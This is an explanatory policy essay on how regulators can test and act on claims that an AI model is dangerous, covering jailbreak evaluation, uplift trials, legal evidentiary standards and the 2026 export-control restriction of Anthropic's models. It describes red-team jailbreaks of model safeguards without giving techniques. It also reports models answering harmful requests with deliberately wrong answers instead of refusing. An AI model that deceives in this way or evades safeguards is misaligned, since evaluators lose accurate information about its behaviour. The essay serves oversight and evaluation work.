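An answer can be detailed and confident but wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models responded to harmful requests with deliberate errors instead of refusing. Five existing evaluation methods classified between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT, which had done well against Mu's human labels, did worst because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a well-made false answer scores high on both.

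The researchers' own method checks each step of an answer against web sources and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. The researchers tested it on answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks, and for three of the benchmarks it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers. But it also accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers. Wu and colleagues didn't check every one of those for errors, so some may have been right, but the result is still a poor basis for letting software decide whether instructions would work.

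Experts can test a claim about hacking by running the model's code on an isolated machine. They can't safely follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen, so they have to judge whether the steps are correct, whether any are missing and whether the intended user could carry them out. At least two experts should do this separately, reading the reported answers mixed with answers from other models without knowing which model wrote each one.

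The experts also need a precise question. MLCommons asked nine reviewers to judge the same 40 answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their reliability score was 0.88 for whether an answer was unsafe overall, but only 0.63 for how much practical help it gave, which matters more to a regulator. For most kinds of harm, MLCommons counts an answer as unsafe if it either gives practical help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. An answer that condones an attack but gives no practical help would therefore count as unsafe, even though it doesn't increase what an attacker can do.

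### Running comparison models

Testers who have reproduced a jailbreak still need to compare the jailbroken model with other models to find out whether the jailbreak adds any danger. According to CyberScoop, US officials reasoned after Amazon's report that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether adversaries would gain anything from the jailbreak.

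Testers should compare the reported model with the best public model from another developer and the best downloadable one. The downloadable model is an especially useful comparison because nobody can recall the copies people already have. Testers should choose the models before seeing any results and give each one the same tools, time and number of attempts.

Testers should find out whether an attacker could get the same help from the comparison model by any practical route. They shouldn't use the same jailbreak prompt on every model, because a prompt designed for one may fail on another that has the same ability. They should try a plain request first, and then a version of the comparison model without safeguards if attackers could make or obtain one, as they often could with a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's.

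The tasks also have to be hard enough to distinguish the models. If every model finds a famous software flaw, testers learn only that the task was easy. Testers should choose some tasks that the reported model can do without its safeguards but the comparison models can't, and check whether the jailbreak gets the public version to do them. If it does, the jailbreak has given users an ability that the comparison models don't. If it fails on all of them but still works on easy tasks, the safeguards are probably still protecting the abilities that matter, though testers need enough attempts to be confident.

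Small samples can mislead here too. If the reported model succeeds in 12 of 60 attempts and the comparison model in 6 of 60, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 20% and 10%, testers need about 200 attempts on each model. Failing to find a difference in a small test doesn't prove that the models are equally capable, so a developer that wants to show no capability gain has an incentive to test as little as possible.

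### Finding out whether people can do more

Comparing models' answers shows what the models can write, but a claim that a model would let someone with little training make a weapon is about what that person could then do. The best way to test such a claim is to give people the model. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make the weapon.

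Such trials are slow, and they need more people to detect a smaller effect. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 50% with it, about 20 people in each group should be enough to show the difference most of the time. If the model raises success only from 10% to 20%, the researchers need about 200 in each group. Even a good trial may not establish whether the claim is true, because volunteers may be less persistent than a determined attacker, and success at a harmless substitute may not carry over to the real task.

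US government practice in this area is still developing. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has published draft guidance on measuring uplift. NIST, its parent agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI, partly to measure how much a model could help a novice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that roughly 30 models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale kept the questions private, so developers can't easily train their models on them.

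When a claim arrives, officials can use DualChem to check quickly whether the model knows much more chemistry than its competitors. The score alone can't show what a novice could make with the model, because a novice may not know what to ask or how to recover from a mistake. But it could help officials decide whether a trial with people is worth the time. Scale also sells testing services, including to governments, so it has an interest in how much officials rely on such tests.

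### Reporting what remains uncertain

Testers should report the version, date, settings and number of attempts, and who or what judged the answers. They should give a range for the success rate as well as a single figure. If 12 of 60 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 32%, before allowing for scoring errors. If testers fail to reproduce the result, "no successes in 60 attempts on the preserved version" is a more useful finding than "false", because a rate of a few per cent is still possible.

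The report should give separate conclusions on whether the model has the claimed ability, whether the safeguards fail and whether attackers gain anything. Testers may be almost certain that a jailbreak works but have no idea whether it gives attackers any added capability, and a single verdict of "confirmed" would hide that difference.

Some evidence has to stay private. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and error rates but withholds the jailbreak prompts, which authorised reviewers can examine under controlled conditions. A regulator could do the same, giving the developer and an agreed outside reviewer access to the full record.

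### Who can do the testing

CAISI has the best access of any American civilian tester. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements with them let staff work in classified settings. It can call on experts from other agencies. But the agreements are voluntary, and NIST describes CAISI's teams as small. The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that everything the government had asked of CAISI would cost up to $84 million, including $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations.

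The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar access to at least one developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both bodies several versions of its classifiers to attack, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic published this account itself, but the account is more credible because it includes unflattering findings.

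Government testers can work quickly when the developer cooperates. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 during the 18 days of export controls. Anthropic had two models off sale, so it had a strong reason to help. A developer whose product is still on the market has less reason to hurry. Building a new test takes much longer. Scale and CAISI released DualChem 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025. A regulator therefore needs suitable tests before a claim arrives.

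The June executive order made it less clear who in the US government should test a disputed model. It divided the work among several bodies, including the NSA and CISA, and didn't give CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

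Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The move might improve coordination, but it would also bring the testers closer to the officials who decide whether to restrict a model, and those officials may prefer a particular test result.

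Outside evaluators such as METR can be more independent of government, but they depend on developers for access. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope of the Hugging Face investigation on July 29, and METR published its report on August 26. Between those dates, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and admitted that it hadn't always caught their mistakes quickly.

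OpenAI also limited the investigation. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and the agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that, apart from cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

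A regulator that hires an outside evaluator can reduce this dependence by itself setting the scope of the test and paying for the computing. It should sign the contract before an emergency, because negotiating access during one could take longer than the test. The contract should let the evaluator tell the regulator everything it finds, even if the developer can keep some of it out of the public report.

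## What the law requires before a regulator acts

An official can question a developer because of a rumour, but usually needs stronger proof to take its model off sale. A standard of evidence is how strong the proof must be before the law permits an action. American law generally sets a higher standard when a mistake would do more damage.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of what it permits |
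|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, more than a hunch | Police stop someone briefly and ask questions |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | A judge issues a search warrant |
| Credible allegation | An accusation with signs of reliability, which officials have reviewed | A state suspends Medicaid payments during an investigation |
| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding | A court upholds an agency's decision |
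| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely true than not | The SEC bars a broker from the industry |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | A state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital |

The order is only approximate in the middle. "Credible allegation" comes from one health programme, and "substantial evidence" is a test that judges apply to a decision an agency has already made. That test is also easier to meet than its name suggests. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied it in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company, partly because DJI was receiving government help. Its public evidence of that help was a news article about China giving DJI and more than 1,600 other companies a status linked to subsidies and tax breaks.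 DJI objected that the article showed only that it could get these benefits, but the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it did.

Courts avoid putting numbers on these standards. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff asked federal judges for percentages in the early 1980s, their answers averaged about 30% for reasonable suspicion, 45% for probable cause and 75% for clear and convincing evidence. In the earlier example of a rival's warning, the chance that the danger was real was 5.8% based on the claim alone, too low for reasonable suspicion, the standard for a police stop. After an independent laboratory reproduced the result, the chance was about 55%, just enough for a preponderance of the evidence.

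A 5% chance that a model helps people make biological weapons warrants some action. The law mostly handles such cases by letting officials investigate with very little evidence and, in some fields, impose temporary measures with a little more. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand records because they suspect a violation, or even just because they want assurance that there isn't one. But an agency needs a statute that gives it this power. CAISI has only voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer can refuse its requests.

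### What police can do with a tip

American judges have often had to decide what police can do with an anonymous tip. In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an unsigned letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back, loaded with drugs. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a hotel room registered in his wife's name and drive north the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

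Before *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had to show separately that an informant was reliable and had a good basis for knowing the facts. An anonymous letter could hardly meet both requirements. In *Gates*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances together. Reliability and basis of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, and so can facts that police confirm for themselves. The letter in that case wrongly said that Sue Gates would fly home, when she rode with her husband, Lance. The Court still found the letter convincing enough because few people would have known the couple's travel plans.

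In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a teenager who matched the description, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the search illegal because the officers had confirmed only details that any passer-by could have seen, and had no other reason to suspect a gun. Likewise, a stranger could correctly describe Fable 5's release date and its fallback to an older model just from following the news, so those details don't support a claim that the model is dangerous.

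The Court declined to decide whether a tip about a grave enough danger, such as a bomb, could justify a search without any sign that the tip was reliable, and that question matters a great deal for AI.

In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Court held by five votes to four that an anonymous tip justified a traffic stop. A woman called 911 to report that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and she gave its model and number plate. Officers found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana. The majority trusted the call because the woman described something that had just happened to her, and because police can trace emergency calls, which discourages lying. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought five minutes of faultless driving should have counted against the suspicion that the driver was drunk.

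These cases limit police searches and don't bind a regulator that wants to restrict a product. But they would help an official decide how much weight to give Amazon's warning about Fable 5. The warning was much stronger than a bare tip because Amazon's researchers had run the tests themselves and Amazon identified itself to officials whose goodwill it needs.

### Medicaid's credible allegations

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has a rule closer to an AI regulator's problem. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a state must suspend payments to a clinic or doctor while it investigates a "credible allegation of fraud", unless it has good cause not to. The allegation can come from any source, which would include a competitor. Federal rules treat it as credible if it has "indicia of reliability" and the state has carefully reviewed the evidence in that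 case. If the allegation comes from a hotline, the state needs further supporting evidence.

The state can suspend payments first and notify the provider up to five days later, or longer if law enforcement asks for a delay. It must describe the general allegations but can withhold the details of the investigation. The provider can then reply in writing. A state has good cause to keep paying if, for example, patients would otherwise lose the only doctor in their community.

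Providers complain that a state can ruin them before it proves anything. In June 2013 New Mexico suspended payments to 15 organisations that supplied most of its publicly funded mental-health care, after outside auditors estimated that it had overpaid them by $36 million. The state brought in companies from Arizona to take over much of the work, and several of the original providers closed. By 2016 the state's attorney general had cleared all 15 of fraud.

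The law describes the power that New Mexico officials used as temporary, but the federal rules set no maximum length for a suspension, and a clinic that depends on Medicaid can't pay its staff for long without that money. An AI regulator could safely copy the test for a credible allegation, including the need for extra evidence behind a hotline tip, but it should be more careful about copying the open-ended suspension. Anthropic survived 18 days without its two newest models, but a startup might not survive that long without its only model.

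### Precaution in Europe

European courts have considered how much evidence of a risk officials need when scientists can't yet say how large it is. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared it would breed bacteria resistant to related medicines for people. Pfizer, the only company that made it, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned it first.

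In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), which Pfizer lost in 2002, the court held that officials don't have to wait for conclusive proof that a risk is real or serious. But they can't rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture with no scientific support. Before acting, they must get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They can reject their advisers' conclusion, as they did in this case, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

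The EU's highest court applied similar reasoning to emergency powers in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (C-236/01) in 2003. Italy had suspended sales of foods made from certain kinds of genetically modified maize, although its national health institute saw no risk to consumers on the evidence available. The court held that a country could use this power only if it had specific evidence of a risk, and left an Italian court to decide whether Italy had such evidence.

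Under these rulings, officials couldn't restrict a model merely because nobody had proved it safe. They probably could if testers had reproduced a serious jailbreak, even before anyone had measured how much it helped an attacker. Claims like Amazon's on its first day fall in between, because a competent source has described a test but nobody else has repeated it. Judges would probably ask whether officials had time to repeat the test before acting.

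The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health adds a duty to keep investigating. Under Article 5.7, a country that lacks enough scientific evidence can adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must then seek the evidence needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case over these duties in 1999. It had required separate pest-control tests for each variety of fruits such as apples and cherries, and defended the rule as provisional. The WTO's appeal judges found that Japan hadn't looked for the missing evidence or reviewed the rule in time.

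This duty matters most when a rival made the claim, because the rival gains from any delay.

### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 with an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow.

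Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under the U.S. Code, that section applies only to technology that several agencies have jointly identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public comment. Commerce asked for comments in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence. But Anthropic's models were three days old, so a challenger could fairly question whether the agencies had identified them through that process.

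The other ground was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The rule doesn't define an unacceptable risk or state how much evidence BIS needs to find one. Once BIS has imposed the requirement, it reviews licence applications with a presumption that it will refuse them.

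The rule concerns who might get hold of the model, so it doesn't matter under the rule whether Amazon's jailbreak was narrow or gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic argued in June. The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would be a better basis for invoking the rule than anything Amazon found. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

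BIS has a written evidentiary test for adding a foreign company to its Entity List, which cuts the company off from American exports. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens US interests, a standard close to the one for a police stop. The military-intelligence rule has no such written standard for sending an American company an is-informed letter.

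Lawyers also doubt that using a model through the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, and the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation, and so could amount to a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak, because BIS doesn't treat handing over a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could work out its source code with enough effort.

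### Why a court could hardly check it

An American company can normally challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge then asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the agency explained it sensibly. Congress exempted export controls from this review in the U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024), which also frees the Commerce Department from the usual duty to give notice of new rules and invite comments. The 1979 export law already included the exemption, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major law of its kind to do so.

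Companies can still go to court to argue that an agency has exceeded its legal powers, but the route is narrow. The textile mill tried it in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put the company on the Entity List, saying it used forced labour in Xinjiang. The company denied this and said that Commerce had offered no specific facts. The judges wouldn't consider whether the facts supported the listing, because that would bring back the review Congress had ruled out. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, because a challenger has to show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute.

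BIS therefore has a published test for the Entity List that courts won't enforce in this way. A similar test for is-informed letters would guide honest officials, but it would give Anthropic little to argue in court unless Congress also changed the exemption.

A challenge to the June letter would have had a better chance if it had argued the law rather than the facts. The section on emerging technology states that Commerce "may not control" certain things, including informational materials such as publications and films. Judges can enforce a firm limit like that, if they accept that an AI model or its answers count as informational materials. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made an argument about informational materials in a lawsuit on June 23. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in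 Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it, and no judge ruled on the letter.

Anthropic could also have argued that the government violated its constitutional rights, which don't depend on the Administrative Procedure Act. Its separate dispute with the Pentagon shows that the outcome would have been uncertain. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation of the company as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation for its speech, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

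By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that its unpredictability could justify treating it as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

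If unpredictability is enough to justify restricting a model, the government could restrict any advanced model, because nobody can fully predict what any of them will do. The ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

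### The EU's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives officials powers that they would normally use in sequence. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information it needs to check compliance. It has to give the legal basis and purpose of the request, but it doesn't have to show that it suspects a violation. Such a request is therefore a suitable response to a claim that looks plausible but nobody has checked.

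Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It must give the developer reasons for the request.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The article also lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but doesn't repeat the evidentiary test for these harsher measures. EU law would still require the Commission to give reasons and choose a proportionate measure, and judges would probably apply the reasoning in *Pfizer*. But a developer challenging a recall would have a stronger case if the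 test applied to recalls too.

Developers who refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against them, though it can skip this period in an emergency. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes on June 12. The Commission hasn't publicly restricted a model, so nobody knows yet how quickly it would move in an emergency.

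### What California and New York can't do

Neither of the two main state laws gives officials a way to take a dangerous model off the market. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include ignoring its own safety framework and making false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would normally have to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence.

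New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They later dropped that ban as part of a deal with the governor that brought the act closer to California's law.

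A developer could therefore release a model with a dangerous ability, describe the danger accurately, follow its own framework and break neither law. Even if a competitor then proved the danger to state officials, the officials couldn't order a recall under either act, though they could pass the evidence to the federal government or try a more general law.

### Secrecy, speed and stated reasons

There are good reasons to let a government act quickly and disclose little when national security is at stake. Attackers can copy a jailbreak if officials publish how it works, and a foreign group that has gained access to a model will learn it has been detected if officials reveal the breach. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and an attack during that time can't be undone. Judges also recognize that they have less experience than intelligence agencies in assessing such threats.

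Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Anthropic complained that it didn't know exactly what it was supposed to fix, and other developers couldn't learn how to avoid the same treatment. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible but called the letter "standardless". S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Officials can threaten companies effectively with a tool they can use without stating their evidence, which is a good reason to limit it.

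Most arguments for secrecy are much stronger reasons to keep details from the public than from the developer. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so officials would have revealed little by telling Anthropic which finding they relied on and what they thought it proved. The need for speed is a reason to delay explaining an order by a few days, but not to leave it unexplained.

The DJI case offers a way to handle evidence that really is secret. The Pentagon had concluded that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it blacked out its whole explanation except the heading. A lower court searched the public record for facts that might support the conclusion and upheld it. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling, because judges can't invent a reason for an agency when they don't know what its reason was. It sent the case back for the lower court to read the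 secret version and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should see some of it. Congress had already required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company on the unclassified part of the list. BIS could do something similar without waiting for Congress. Moloney (2025) argues that it should give companies on the Entity List fact-based reasons and cite the part of the export law behind them.

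A lasting solution probably needs a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models only if Congress creates it, and think such a system would survive even if the First Amendment protects some of the models' output. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The think tank often criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had proposed a similar power for the government to block a model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political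 favouritism.

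## Acting before the facts are settled

Officials who have the legal power to restrict a model must decide whether to do so while testers are still checking the claim that it is dangerous. Such a temporary restriction, called an interim measure, burdens the model's users and developer whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

A measure is worth taking when

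p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that the claim is true, H is the expected harm per day if the claim is true, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs per day.

In an example with invented figures, the model does $300 million of harm a day if the claim is true. Withdrawing the model would prevent 80% of that harm and cost $20 million a day in lost work and sales, so it is worth doing when p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 20 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or about 8%. A narrow block on the reported behaviour would prevent 60% of the harm and cost $2 million a day, so it is worth doing when p is above 2 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or about 1%.

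When p is above 8%, both measures prevent more expected harm than they cost. Withdrawal prevents $60 million more harm a day than the narrow block if the claim is true, but it costs $18 million more a day even if the claim is false. The narrow block is therefore the better choice until p reaches 30%. The table shows the expected loss per day in millions of dollars, counting both the remaining harm and the cost of the measure.

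| Chance the claim is true | Do nothing | Narrow block | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| 5.8% | 17.4 | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 55% | 165.0 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

The 5.8% and 55% come from the earlier example of a rival's warning, and are the chances before and after an independent laboratory reproduced the result. Withdrawing the model would be worse than doing nothing when regulators have only the rival's word for the result, but it is the best of the three options once the laboratory has reproduced it.

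Officials have to set p to the probability of the same danger whose damage H measures. In June, nearly everyone accepted that Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. If an official had used the near-certainty of that bypass as p and the damage from an unrestricted cyberweapon as H, the formula would have justified withdrawing almost any advanced model, because almost all of them have narrow jailbreaks.

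H may also be the least certain of the four numbers. If H were actually $30 million a day, withdrawal would be justified only at a probability above 83% and the narrow block only above 11%, so at 5.8% officials should do neither.

### What a two-day test is worth

Suppose a two-day test detects the danger 80% of the time if it is real and raises a false alarm 4% of the time if it isn't. If p starts at 5.8%, the test has about an 8% chance of coming back positive. A positive result would raise p to 55%, and officials would replace the narrow block with a withdrawal, which is better by $15 million a day. A negative result would lower p to about 1.3%, which is still just above the threshold for the narrow block, so officials would keep the block.

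The test is therefore worth about 8.4% of $15 million, or $1.3 million, for each day that officials act on its result. If they would otherwise have kept a block in place for a month without testing, the test is worth about $35 million, far more than it is likely to cost.

Regulators need fast testers most when they have no mild measures available. If officials could only withdraw the model or leave it alone, the test would be worth over $9 million a day. They would leave the model alone at a 5.8% probability of danger, but a positive test would prompt them to withdraw it, which would save $112 million a day.

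Officials also have to choose what to do while the two-day test runs. At a probability of 5.8%, the expected loss is about $18 million if they impose the narrow block, $35 million if they do nothing and $47 million if they withdraw the model. At 55%, doing nothing during the test would cost $224 million more than withdrawing the model at once.

### Harm that officials can't undo

The formula gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of cost, even though a developer can put a withdrawn model back on sale, while deaths and an attacker's knowledge of how to build a weapon are permanent. This is a reason for officials to act at a lower probability when the harm is permanent, which they could do openly by giving such harm extra weight. If they count it double, the threshold for withdrawal in the example falls from about 8% to about 4%.

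Some harms from a restriction are permanent too. A startup can go bankrupt during a short suspension, and a hospital can suffer an attack through a security flaw that the restricted model would have found. These harms deserve the same extra weight as permanent harms from the model itself.

Officials have to act before the release of a model that anyone can download. Restricting it afterwards would have almost no effect, because people will keep the copies they have.

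The formula works badly when the alleged harm is enormous and there is almost no evidence for it. If someone claims that a model will cause $1 trillion of harm a day, the formula justifies withdrawing it at a probability of one in 40,000. Nobody can distinguish that probability from one in four million, so an official who followed the formula would withdraw a model whenever someone alleged a large enough harm, even without evidence. It makes more sense to respond to such a claim with cheap measures and a quick test, and to require some specific evidence before a withdrawal. The European court took a similar approach when it ruled out acting on a purely hypothetical risk.

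### When nobody can state the probability

Officials often can't say whether p is 10% or 25%, but in the example they don't need to, because the narrow block is the best choice at both. They only need to agree on where p falls relative to the thresholds.

If they can't agree even on that, they can compare the worst mistake each option could lead to. Suppose they know only that p is between 1% and 50%. If they do nothing and p is 50%, they lose $100 million a day more than they would have with the best option. If they withdraw the model and p is 1%, they lose about $18 million more. If they choose the narrow block, the most they can lose is $12 million more, when p is 50%. The narrow block therefore has the smallest worst mistake, and choosing on that basis is called minimax regret. The answer depends on the range. If it were 5% to 60%, withdrawal would be slightly better.

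### Measures from mild to severe

The mildest measure is to ask the developer for its logs and have it preserve the disputed version of the model. This doesn't stop attacks, but it takes very little effort, and officials can't put it off. Anthropic said in June that it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so a regulator that took six weeks to ask might find the records gone.

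Under **heightened monitoring**, the developer searches for the reported technique every day, closes the accounts that use it and tells officials what it finds. This can work against hackers, who usually need many requests to carry out an attack, but it is a poor defence against someone designing a pathogen, because one good answer may be enough and the developer may find the exchange too late.

A **targeted filter** blocks the reported behaviour or sends the request to a weaker model. A good one takes time to build, and Anthropic's was not ready until the end of June. The company could probably have built a cruder one within days by widening its safety margin around security work, though this would have blocked more harmless requests.

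Officials can also limit the model to **vetted users**. The Commerce Department did this on June 26, when it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to its letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This keeps the model available to some defenders, but Luta Security expects that most small organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

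A suspension takes the model away from everyone. It makes sense when tests have found a grave danger that no filter covers, or when the developer refuses to act. Officials don't have to try every milder measure first if the danger is already highly probable.

### What makes an interim measure fair

Officials who act quickly will sometimes be wrong, so the process should help them discover their mistakes. They should give the developer the report behind the claim, because a developer can't fix or rebut something that officials describe only as a national security threat. They can remove the source's name first, and let only a few of the developer's staff read any dangerous details.

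The developer then needs a short time to answer, perhaps a day. In the example, at 55%, delaying a withdrawal by a day costs $112 million with no other measure in place, but only $15 million with the narrow block in place. So officials can usually wait for the developer's answer if they impose the milder measure first.

Officials should put their reasons in writing. A page is enough to explain what they have checked, what they still don't know and why a milder measure wouldn't be sufficient.

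An expiry date on a restriction forces regulators to decide again once they know more. Without one, they have little reason to lift the restriction, because people would blame them for an attack that used the model but probably not for one that the model would have helped defenders prevent.

The order should also state a testable condition for lifting it. For example, the regulator could lift it if the technique fails in all 300 attempts on the new version, which by the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1%. The order should not require the developer to prove that the model is safe, because no developer can.

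### Trading suspensions

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The SEC doesn't have to prove fraud first. Circumstances that might lead to a suspension include questions about the accuracy of a company's public statements or about possible market manipulation, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

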